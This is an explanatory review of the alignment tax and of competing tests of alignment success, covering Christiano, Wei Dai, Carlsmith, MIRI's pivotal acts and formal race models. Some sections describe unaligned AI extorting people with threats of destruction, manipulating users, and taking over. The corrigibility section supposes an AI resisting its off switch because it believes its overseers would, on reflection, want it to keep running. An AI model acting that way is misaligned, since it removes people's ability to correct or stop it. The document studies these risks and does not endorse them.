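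If aligned AI leaves 20 percent to people and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants, the monitors must confiscate at least 40 percent of what each caught variant holds. The monitors may themselves be AI systems from the same population, in which case they catch a smaller share of misaligned variants as misalignment spreads. Suppose they catch half when misalignment is rare and confiscate 80 percent. Misaligned variants then die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more.

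How much this matters depends on what people do with their 20 percent. If they consume it, the aligned side grows more slowly. If they invest it through other aligned systems, that share still grows under human control, and Mohseni's model would overstate the loss because it includes only what the AI keeps.

### Threats and destruction

Taylor's theorem assumes a fixed total, but in a real conflict one side can destroy what the other has. In Christiano's example, 99 percent of agents hold one set of values and 1 percent hold another. The minority threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half, and the majority has no equivalent strategy. Christiano had no firm view on how serious this problem was, but could imagine it being a big deal.

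Mohseni's account of bargaining helps to explain why size offers little protection here. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. In the simplest version of the standard theory, two equally skilled bargainers each get that amount plus half of whatever an agreement saves. The result then depends on what the unaligned AI can credibly threaten to do:

| Threat by an AI that holds 1% | People's share if talks fail | AI's share if talks fail | People's share after a deal |
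|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Destroy half of what people own | 49.5% | 1% | 74.25% |
| Destroy everything, including its own 1% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

People could make the last threat too, but this would not restore their 99 percent, because both sides would still have nothing if the talks failed. Making such threats impossible to carry out would help, as would convincing the AI that people will never give in to them. The table also assumes that the AI really would destroy its own share, but an AI that wanted to use its resources might not.

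An agent that cares little about survival can also use dangerous technologies that others avoid. Christiano didn't think this mattered much, since causing extinction by accident seemed far harder than causing it on purpose. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented on the essay, replied that some people might want everyone dead, for instance to end suffering, and might build AI for that purpose. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

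### Human weaknesses

People need to stay alive, partly because they value living and partly because an AI that serves them has to learn what they want. An unaligned AI could exploit this by threatening to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on. Machines also have weaknesses, since they need power stations and chip factories, so either side could have the advantage. As a last resort, Christiano suggested keeping some people in cold storage and reviving them later. He thought this could work and was almost certain it would not be needed, though most people would be very unhappy with a world that required it.

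If an AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, an attacker might be able to redirect it by changing Paul's mind, without killing anybody. Paul could protect himself by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but most people would find this harder to accept than hiding from physical danger.

It may also be easier to persuade people to adopt a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than subtler values. People who hold the simple view could then use persuasion as a strategy that their opponents can't copy. Christiano considered this more important than people's physical vulnerability because it can happen before AI becomes very powerful.

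Christiano concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to act on, and that its failures should be studied as separate risks. He added that a large majority need not copy a harmful minority, because it can stop it. Readers could record on the essay's page how likely they thought it that the assumption is a good enough approximation. Of the 23 who did, only four gave a figure above 50 percent, and the median was 28 percent. They were a small, self-selected group, so the poll mainly shows that people who knew the argument disagreed about its conclusion.

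### Deferring to users or planning freely

Wei Dai's main objection concerned corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it, oversee it and shut it down. Christiano had described a corrigible AI as one that serves its user's short-term preferences, including the preference to remain in control. But users make mistakes, and they can't follow very complicated plans. Wei Dai argued that an aligned AI that defers to its user's mistakes will lose to an unaligned AI that plans freely for the long term. Safety and competitiveness would then conflict even if both systems were equally intelligent.

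Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something like making money while keeping the user in control of the company and its profits, rather than an instruction such as "start a car company". Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier posts had described much narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Wei Dai suspected that the vague term allowed Christiano to use the narrow meaning when arguing that the AI was safe and the broad one when arguing that it was competitive.

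Christiano answered that the narrow systems were steps in training. The AI that people eventually deployed would learn from a still more capable AI, which would use everything that unaligned systems knew to judge what each resource is worth. He also explained that he meant preferences on reflection, roughly what users would want if they had thought the matter through. A user who has never heard of some rare mineral might still want the AI to buy a mine that produces it, because on reflection the user would want whatever gives people more control later. Christiano thought that even an AI that understood nothing else about its user should do at least as well as looking for plans that are useful for many goals.

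This reply removes much of the conflict over resources but makes it harder to say what corrigibility requires. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had defined a corrigible AI as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Wei Dai noted that an AI guided by preferences on reflection might resist someone reaching for the off switch if it believed that person would, on reflection, want it to keep running. The AI could be wrong about that, or use a bad method to predict how people would reflect.

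Christiano said that corrigibility differed from satisfying preferences on reflection, and that developers might want to enforce corrigibility always, as a precaution. This would make the AI safer but would bring back Wei Dai's original problem whenever a user interfered by mistake. Christiano accepted that the AI would still have to be trying to do the right thing, and said the plan was most likely to fail on this point.

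Wei Dai also asked what would happen if users failed to realise that some kind of resource was valuable. Christiano replied that if users expect other agents' resources to prove more useful than their own, their AI would serve them better by gathering the same resources. Wei Dai answered with the example of a chess game against a superhuman AI. You can see that your opponent is getting better positions, but your only option is to let your own AI choose every move and play purely to win.

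Christiano's argument is convincing for money or computing power, which people can recognise as useful without understanding the plan behind them, but it is less convincing for control. Chess has a clear definition of winning, but somebody has to decide what counts as people still being in charge, and an AI that chooses every action may end up deciding that too. Commenting on *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018), Christiano had already agreed that corrigibility, if it is a useful concept, "has definitely not been pinned down yet", and that no known training method would ensure it.

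### Values that put everything into growth

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expected that human workers would eventually be unable to compete with AI in almost any job. Human values might still be competitive if AI did the work and people decided what it was for. The ordinary alignment tax, which comes from the difficulty of making AI pursue what people value, would then be one of several handicaps. Another comes from the values themselves, because an AI that refuses to lie, steal or exploit anyone has fewer strategies than a rival willing to do those things. A better alignment method will not remove this handicap, because people want the AI to refuse.

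Carlsmith distinguishes such handicaps from negative-sum contests, which leave all participants worse off. In an arms race, both sides would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings on something else. In a race to settle space, each party might use huge amounts of resources to travel slightly faster, although all would prefer to go slowly. Everyone gains from an agreement to stop, and Carlsmith was fairly optimistic that future technology would make such agreements easier to keep.

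Agreements to slow a race don't help against a rival that values the race itself. Carlsmith's main example is an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible, which he compared to locusts. On reaching a new galaxy, such an agent might burn most of it to reach the next one 1 percent faster. An AI that wanted paperclips might agree to a slower race to avoid wasting so much material, but the locust-like agent would refuse because fast consumption is its goal.

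Christiano argued that the speed of settling space hardly matters, since human decisions might change it by decades while astronomical events take billions of years. This is true of a civilisation expanding alone, but if groups are competing for territory, a lead of a few decades could decide which of them gets a galaxy.

One commenter on the talk replied that defence in space is probably much easier than attack. Distances are vast and travel takes a lot of resources, so whoever arrives first can protect a region with a small part of what they have. The commenter put the chance of this at about 80 percent and concluded that leaving locust-like agents completely alone would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average, assuming that everything is lost if defence is not much easier. The commenter acknowledged that the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets. Another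 reader doubted that easy defence was compatible with vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. The first commenter thought there was perhaps a 40 percent chance that triggering vacuum decay was physically possible.

Carlsmith was wary of confident claims about space warfare, and the 80 percent is only a guess. Even if defence is easy, it protects only the territory each side has already settled. Easy defence would make the early race more important, because nobody could later take territory from a faster rival.

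An audience member asked whether such asymmetries might help good values as often as they hurt them. Carlsmith admitted that his argument was slightly unfair, since he could pick the most dangerous rival from all possible value systems, and the real world might never produce that one. But he thought that competition pushes agents to become more like the locusts, because those that come to value growth for its own sake tend to outcompete the rest. He was not sure that the resulting world would be worthless, since its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious.

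The remaining option is to limit competition. Governments could ban the creation of agents with such values, or restrict reproduction, military build-up and the settlement of space. Carlsmith thought the best futures would need a good deal of this restriction, although the prospect frightened him. An authority strong enough to enforce these limits everywhere could become totalitarian or stop people from learning and experimenting. It would also have to act early, since it might never catch an agent that had left for another galaxy at close to the speed of light.

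### What a better alignment method could fix

An alignment method that cost nothing would make people's AI as good at finding strategies as any rival's. It would not give people the same needs and scruples as their rivals, and many of the failures come from those differences:

| Failure | With alignment at no cost | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursues goals of its own | Fixed | |
| AI follows its user's mistakes | Fixed only if the method also captures what users would want on reflection | A clear definition of staying in control |
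| Rivals manipulate people | Smaller, since aligned AI can warn people and check claims | Limits on who can reach them |
| People must stay alive | Remains | Protection against plagues and other attacks |
| Rivals threaten destruction | Remains | Disarming them, or credibly refusing to give in |
| People spend instead of investing | Remains | More saving, or taxes on rivals' savings |
| People reject cruel or dishonest strategies | Remains | Laws that bind everyone |
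| Rivals care only about growth | Remains | Bans before such agents spread |

Aligned AI could help with the measures in the last column, for example by designing vaccines or checking that others keep to an agreement. But most of these measures work only if the majority acts together and is strong enough to make the minority comply. People with 99 percent of the world's resources could probably do this if they agreed on what to forbid. With 55 percent, they could tolerate much less disagreement among themselves, and the efficiency of their AI would do little to make up for that.

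## Other tests of success in alignment

The competitiveness test suits a world in which many developers keep competing and nobody stops the reckless ones. Under other conditions, a safe system could lag far behind unsafe rivals and still do what people need. Researchers have proposed several other tests of success, which differ mainly in their assumptions about what the rest of the world will do.

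Wei Dai gave one reason to look for alternatives. An AI that is both aligned and efficient almost certainly exists among all possible programs, so researchers are unlikely to find a deep reason why nobody could build one. But building it will probably take much more time and money than building an unaligned one. An aligned AI has at its core a human controller or a complicated process for working out values, which makes it harder to design, maintain and defend against attack than an AI with a simple goal, such as maximising paperclips. Its developers also have to preserve its alignment every time they improve the design.

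Christiano replied that he wasn't counting on alignment without any loss of capability. If some line of AI research had no recipe for turning its products into competitive safe systems, he expected to be able to show this and persuade people to treat that research with care. Wei Dai doubted that they would be persuaded, since they could always hope for some other way to build competitive aligned AI. A combination of two techniques might also lack a recipe even if each technique had one. Christiano planned to work through the techniques and then the combinations that developers seemed likely to use. That order is sensible, but unsafe AI could still arrive before the recipes are finished.

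### What different plans ask of a system

Wei Dai also compared five "success stories", or imagined routes to a good outcome:

- An autonomous AI takes over the world and runs it according to human values.
- A more limited AI performs one decisive task and then waits for instructions.
- Corrigible AI systems serve many different users and compete with each other and with any unaligned AI.
- Governments hold back dangerous AI while people use limited, fairly safe AI to cure diseases and solve other problems.
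- A leading project uses AI research assistants to extend its lead.

Only the corrigible competitors must lose no capability to safety measures. Wei Dai thought research assistants could accept some loss and the other three could accept it freely, but the first two stories need a large lead over everyone else and the fourth needs strong international coordination. Rohin Shah, whom Wei Dai credited with the fourth story, thought the coordination might be unnecessary if the limited AI turned out to be competitive without it.

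The ratings, which are one person's judgement, show that the competitiveness test fits one of the five plans much better than the others. That plan is also the only one in which more than a small number of people get to use the safe AI.

### One decisive task

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to put most of its hope in an AI built for a few limited jobs. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes such a system as one that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. If somebody asks it to paint a car pink, it paints one car and stops. It can ask its users questions before and during the work, and its developers can try to keep it no more powerful than the work requires. Telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing the patients is difficult, but it may be easier than telling it everything people value. Arbital suggests this could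 reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

The task has to change the situation permanently, or at least for long enough to solve the remaining problems. Arbital's *Pivotal act* gives the example of an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. In one calendar month, each copy could do more than 800 years of work on alignment. The copies might still fail, but they would no longer be short of time. Curing cancer, making a billion dollars or proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't count as pivotal.

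MIRI (2017) arrived at its plan by reasoning backwards from a good long-term future. People would need a stable period in which to decide what they wanted, so somebody would first have to end the immediate danger from AI. MIRI expected this to take new technology, developed with the help of an aligned AGI that had only the capabilities needed for the job. The AGI's builders would still have to work as hard as possible on safety. They would also need tight security, trustworthy leaders and a long enough lead to spend a lot of time on safety measures. MIRI knew of no project that met all its conditions.

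This test sets an absolute standard of effectiveness. A system passes if it can do the task before a rival causes a catastrophe, even if an unsafe system could do the same task at a tenth of the cost.

In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Christiano discussed a MIRI example in which an AI has to copy a strawberry without disturbing anything else too badly. He agreed that aligned AI should be able to do this, but thought the example made it easy to forget competitiveness, since it is odd to ask whether an AI makes a strawberry as well as anyone else could. He guessed that MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI that does one thing because MIRI was more pessimistic about alignment.

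The two sides also disagreed about what counts as success. MIRI wanted success to resolve a list of future challenges. Christiano wanted to leave the next generation, which he expected to consist mostly of AI, in about as good a position as people are in now. MIRI's aim requires an AI that can end the danger, while Christiano's requires AI that can stay competitive until the next generation takes over.

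In the comments on Arbital's page, Christiano objected that an AI that relies on people for every medium-term or long-term decision would be at a huge disadvantage. People would need AI advice to make those decisions, and the AIs giving that advice would need human decisions too, so the human work could grow exponentially. He preferred an AI that predicts what its user would say and only occasionally asks. Yudkowsky replied that predicting people this well could be much harder than teaching an AI to make a burrito with few side effects and report any large ones beforehand. Christiano's objection is serious for an AI that runs a company for ten years, but much less serious for one that can finish a single job with a few dozen instructions.

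Finding a suitable job for a limited system is harder. Yudkowsky has argued that no act is both weak enough to be safe without solving alignment and strong enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. His example of a strong enough act was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. This removes much of the appeal of a limited system, because an AI capable of such an act would already be very dangerous.

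Even planning such an act could do harm. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that a team planning to shut down other projects by force would come to distrust its own members and feel pressure to act before competitors could stop it. Critch (2022) added in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that other laboratories would fear the team and rush to carry out decisive acts of their own. A plan that depends on a long lead could therefore shorten that lead. The team would also still control a very powerful tool after the emergency, which Arbital's page acknowledges would be a continuing temptation.

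MIRI no longer relies on this plan. It concluded that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed", and later made an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI its main policy goal (MIRI, 2024).

### Good enough to do alignment research

A safe AI that could never compete commercially might still be useful as an alignment researcher. Leike argues that even an alignment tax of 1,000 percent could be bearable for this use, but his argument holds only if the tax doesn't compound from one generation of AI to the next. After ten generations, aligned AI would cost about 2.6 times as much to use as unaligned AI if each generation raised the relative cost by 10 percent, and 1,024 times as much if each generation doubled it.

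*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* also considers a search for a single method that would work for all later systems. The test is then whether people can pay for the search before it is too late. If it would cost $1 billion with untaxed AI and the world could raise $50 billion, a tenfold increase in cost would be affordable but a hundredfold increase would not. Leike thought either might be acceptable, depending on the figures.

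The test assumes that the AI is capable of the research. More computing power allows more attempts at a proof or an experiment, but it may not help if the safe system never produces the necessary idea. The test also assumes that alignment research keeps pace with the rest of AI. A company could use its safe model for alignment research and a faster, less safe one to build the next generation of models, and the alignment tax would then slow only the alignment research.

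Someone also has to be able to tell good research from bad. Leike expected people to need AI tools for this, which were still in development when he wrote. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time of its 2017 plan, are more pessimistic. They believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. If they are right, people may also fail to notice when an AI's solution is wrong.

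Christiano's answer was to go in small steps. He told AI Impacts that he only wanted to create something slightly more capable than a person, which would then help create something slightly more capable again. At each step, cleverer researchers would keep the process on track. As he understood them, MIRI's researchers expected small errors to grow from step to step until the process failed. The two sides had not made much progress on this disagreement. It is central to the test because a slow and expensive first assistant may be enough if errors shrink as the researchers improve, but if errors grow, even a cheap and fast one may not be.

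Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* includes automated alignment researchers among the intermediate milestones that could help make alignment feasible. Calling them intermediate seems right, because even a good automated researcher does not itself protect anyone from a rival's unsafe AI.

### Keeping control and gaining the main benefits

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines success by two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means that at least some people can get most of the good that superintelligent AI could do, where "superintelligent" means far better than any human expert at almost every mental task.

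By Carlsmith's definition, people solve the problem only if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent AI agents, and become able to use the agents' main helpful abilities safely. He says people could also succeed without solving it. They could avoid the problem by not building such agents, or handle it by building them but using them only for a few safe purposes, such as mathematics research. He calls staying safe but missing the main benefits "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary.

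The word *main* allows a considerable tax. Suppose an unsafe AI designs a drug in two months, a safe one takes four, and testing the drug on patients takes four years either way. The safe AI is half as fast at designing the drug, but patients wait only 4 percent longer, 52 months instead of 50. Carlsmith points out that where experiments or construction are the bottleneck, the most powerful AI may have only a small advantage over something weaker.

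Carlsmith asks only for "adequately competitive safety", which means that the alignment tax is low enough, given the actual competition, to prevent a loss of control. He rejects the demand that safe AI keep up with even extremely careless developers because it is stricter than necessary. A very large tax might be acceptable in a world with one cautious developer, but even a small one might be too much in a close race.

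Carlsmith acknowledges that, by this definition, somebody could solve the alignment problem and the world could still lose control soon afterwards. Another developer's rogue AI might already be loose, or the people with safe AI might have too little power to stop more reckless groups. He replies that they would at least have safe, superintelligent help in dealing with the danger. Most other developers would also have reasons to avoid losing control, so better information and shared safety methods might make them more careful.

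Carlsmith's condition is closer than Christiano's to what people ultimately need, but it is harder to use as a guide for research. Researchers can try to compare a safe system with an unsafe one in a laboratory, but they can't determine there whether a 30 percent tax is low enough, because that depends on how many careless developers there will be and what others will do about them.

The two tests also treat voluntary transfers of power differently. If people freely gave most of the world's resources to law-abiding AI systems with legal rights, Carlsmith would not call this a loss of control, though he says it could still be bad. By Christiano's test, people would have lost most of their influence.

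### A fixed ceiling on risk

Another approach is to decide how much risk is acceptable and hold every system to that limit, whatever its rivals do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to show that a system meets such a limit. Developers would need a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the risk. The guarantee is only as reliable as the model and the statement. If the model leaves out a way for the AI to cause harm, the proof doesn't cover it.

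The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed a different kind of safeguard called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world. It could estimate the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit.

A ceiling on risk doesn't require a system to reach any particular level of effectiveness. A system could be a hundred times as expensive as its rivals and still pass. But careful developers alone can't keep the world's risk low. Suppose nine developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and a tenth has a 1 in 20 chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.1 percent. If the tenth developer also kept to 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 0.1 percent, so almost all the benefit comes from making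 that developer comply.

Supporters can reply that a ceiling is meant to become law. It gives inspectors something definite to check, and developers can't excuse a dangerous system by pointing to a more dangerous competitor. The halt that MIRI now wants is an extreme version that would bind everyone until people understood AI far better. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement under which no country would allow the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose enforcing it with legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification. They believe this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will does not yet exist and that progress in AI could make the agreement less effective.

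### Tests for society as a whole

All these tests can miss problems that arise when many people use many AI systems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), by Critch and David Krueger (2020), distinguishes between one person or group relying on one AI system and many people or groups relying on many systems. A method that works for one user and one system may not be enough when users want incompatible things and their systems affect each other.

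For example, suppose a hundred companies fish in a sea that can replace 1,000 tonnes of fish a year. Each company catches 10 tonnes a year, then buys an AI that raises its catch to 15. Every system obeys its owner, has no plans of its own and is as effective as any rival, but the companies now take 1,500 tonnes a year and the fish run out. More effective AI would only deplete the fish faster. The companies need a way to agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them, and AI could help with that.

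A test at this level measures whether people can still collectively steer what happens. It therefore has to cover who gets access to safe AI and whose wishes the AI follows, as well as how well it works. Carlsmith also raises the possibility that AI systems have interests that matter morally. If they do, some ways of controlling them could be unjust even if they kept people safe.

Such a broad test is difficult to apply, and people can claim that almost any project helps to meet it. Arbital warns against such arguments, for example that studying unemployment among lorry drivers reduces the risk from AI because it could help growth, make countries friendlier and so prevent an arms race. The test is more useful when it specifies a particular outcome. Critch gave the example of a much more secure internet, with a network of devices that could use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running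 rogue AI. Different companies and governments could each build and install a part, so no single group would have to impose the whole system.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening than destroying GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. Critch admitted that the example needed many more details and that the coordination might fail. Spreading the work among many institutions makes the builders less alarming to each other, but somebody still has to decide when to switch off another country's computers.

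### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Required effectiveness | Need for coordination | What would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Nearly that of the best unsafe system | Low | Unsafe systems gain resources much faster |
| One decisive task | Enough for the task, in time | Low if the project has a long lead | No suitable task exists, or a rival acts first |
| Alignment research | Enough to keep pace with AI progress | Low at first, high if research falls behind | New models arrive before anyone can align them |
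| Safety and Benefits | Enough for the main benefits and for the actual competition | Depends on the rivals | Rogue AI becomes dominant, or the main benefits stay out of reach |
| Fixed risk ceiling | None | High | A system exceeds the limit, or nobody can show that it doesn't |
| Society as a whole | Enough for people to steer events together | High | Each system serves its owner, but people jointly lose control |

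Suppose a company builds a safe system that is half as efficient as its best unsafe rival. The safe system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever causing a catastrophe, compared with 1 in 20 for the rival.

The safe system fails the competitiveness test. In Christiano's model, its user receives about 0.50 from each unit of resources, compared with 0.95 for the rival's user. A government would have to tax the rival's returns at about 47 percent to make the two equally attractive. Christiano thought society could manage a 10 percent gap but probably not a tenfold one. The gap here is about twofold, so it's unclear from his guesses whether society could cope.

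The same system might be good enough if it is needed for only one decisive task. If the unsafe system would need six months, the safe one would need a year, which is acceptable if nobody else causes a disaster in the meantime. But the efficiency figure isn't enough to tell whether the safe system can do the task at all. It could be half as efficient on average because it takes twice as long on everything, or because it does half of its tasks perfectly and can't do the rest.

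If a safe system is half as efficient as an unsafe one at alignment research, the research costs twice as much, a tax of 100 percent. Work that would have taken 1 percent of a new model's development budget then takes 2 percent, which few companies would find prohibitive. If the company can run twice as many copies in parallel, the research may take no longer. But if each step depends on the last and the safe system takes twice as long on each, a two-year project takes four years, and the next generation of AI may arrive before it is finished.

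By Carlsmith's standard, the system could well provide the main benefits, as the drug example suggests. Whether the world also achieves Safety depends mostly on the rival. If the rival's owners keep using it, there is still a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe, however safe the other system is.

A regulator with a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would approve the safe system and ban the rival, whose risk is 500 times the limit. The difference in efficiency would then matter only because it could tempt people to break the law. But a regulator who checked systems one at a time could approve so many that their combined risk became a problem. If a thousand companies each built a different system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, all of the systems would be approved, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 percent if the risks were independent.

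## Models of rivalry between cautious and careless developers

Whether a safe system is good enough depends largely on what rivals do, and rivals react to each other. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so it may decide to test less. Researchers use formal models to find where such reactions end. These models take the cost of safety as given, and the end point is an equilibrium, where no developer can do better by changing only its own choices.

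### A race in which safety costs points

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

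A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The alignment tax is heavier when μ is smaller. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point compared with taking no precautions. That point equals the whole range in capability between the weakest and strongest possible teams if μ is 1, and a quarter of that range if μ is 4.

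When two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose s = 0.5 in equilibrium, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. Each extra win is worth 0.5 to it, so it would gain 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI would be one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, so it would also lose 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its level of safety.

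For n teams, the same reasoning gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Teams therefore choose complete safety only if it reduces their capability by no more than 1/(en) of the range of capability. Two bitter rivals will give up to half the range for complete safety, and five will give up to a fifth. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 will give up as much as the whole range.

The safety level a team chooses depends on what it knows about the other teams' capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones take more care. With two teams and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of half its capability, up to the maximum of 1. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.6, with e still 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the runner-up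 could overtake it only with a safety level below zero, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose a higher level, the runner-up could take some care and still win. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

The formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
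| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Lower enmity and a lighter tax reduce the risk in every column. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and the tax is light. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

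The result about information depends on the strong assumption that the team with the highest score wins, however small its lead. Under that assumption, a team that sees a close rival knows that a tiny cut in safety could decide the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) instead assumes that a lead improves the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Competitors who learn that they are close still cut safety, but those who learn that they are far apart compete less. In this model, public information is less risky than private information unless small leads are very decisive. They probably aren't that decisive in AI, where progress depends partly on unpredictable ideas, so the case for secrecy looks weak.

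### When developers spend the savings on performance

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the risk always falls when safety precautions slow a team less, because skipping them then gains the team less of a lead. But developers could also use a safety breakthrough to build more powerful systems at the old level of risk. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this choice that shows the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety.

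Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* calls the reaction risk compensation. Cyclists may ride less carefully when they wear helmets, but this usually cancels only part of the helmets' benefit. Competition can cancel all of the benefit of a safety breakthrough, because a company that doesn't use the breakthrough to improve performance may lose to one that does.

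Suppose, using invented numbers, that competition leads companies to accept a 4 percent risk of disaster, and that each unit of performance adds one percentage point of risk. They build systems with a performance of 4. A breakthrough then halves the risk per unit. The same systems would now carry a 2 percent risk, but the companies can raise performance to 8, which brings the risk back to 4 percent. If going beyond a performance of 5 is too expensive, they stop there and the risk falls to 2.5 percent.

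Companies already careless enough to be at that limit would see their risk fall from 5 to 2.5 percent. Small safety improvements may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, while cautious companies have more room to put the savings into performance. However, Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that safety improvements could encourage research that raises the limit. In some versions of the model, a breakthrough even increases total risk, but this requires restrictive assumptions and is unlikely in practice.

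One economic model suggests that risk compensation would only partly offset the benefit of better safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept their research shares unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. For productivity improvements of 25 to 100 percent, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they show that safety research can still reduce risk in a strong race.

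### Cheaper computing and help for one developer

Cheaper computing power also reduces the cost of safety, though it makes performance cheaper as well. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked which effect would be stronger. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

- performance = B × (computing for performance)^β
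- safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × (performance)^−θ

Safety here means the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance work, while α and β measure how quickly extra computing helps. If the safety tax, θ, is positive, more powerful systems need more safety work to stay equally safe, and if it is negative, better performance makes safety easier.

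For identical developers who pay the same price, more expensive computing makes the race safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a price cut leads every developer to use four times as much computing for each purpose. Performance doubles, and odds of 9 to 1 against a disaster improve to about 12.7 to 1 if θ is 0.5 but worsen to 4.5 to 1 if θ is 2. So whether a government should want cheap or expensive computing depends on how fast the tax grows with performance.

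A government could also subsidise one developer. A small subsidy may make the race more dangerous, but a large enough one makes it almost perfectly safe, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. This works only if the developer wants performance in order to win, since one that valued better AI for its own sake might keep spending on performance.

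Subsidising the developer that fears disasters more can backfire, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. In many cases it is safer to subsidise the rival, which then feels less pressure, while the cautious developer gives up less safety to compete. Jensen and colleagues also considered developers who disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the one who thinks safety is hard, provided the disagreement is large enough. They checked these claims by solving the model for many settings but did not prove them in general.

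### Races that unfold over time

In the models of Armstrong, Jensen and their colleagues, developers make one decision and then see who wins. The companies in Gan's model also decide only once, by fixing the share of their computing that goes to capability research, but the model tracks the danger month by month. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule set to maximise their combined payoff.

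| Companies | Computing for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 81% |
| Three, one of which slows down alone | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

When the three companies race, they stop adding delay at a point where one more month by all of them would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to about 27 percent. Under the common rule, they keep adding delay until another month would raise that chance by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Most of the difference comes from the prize for arriving early, and the rest arises because each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds.

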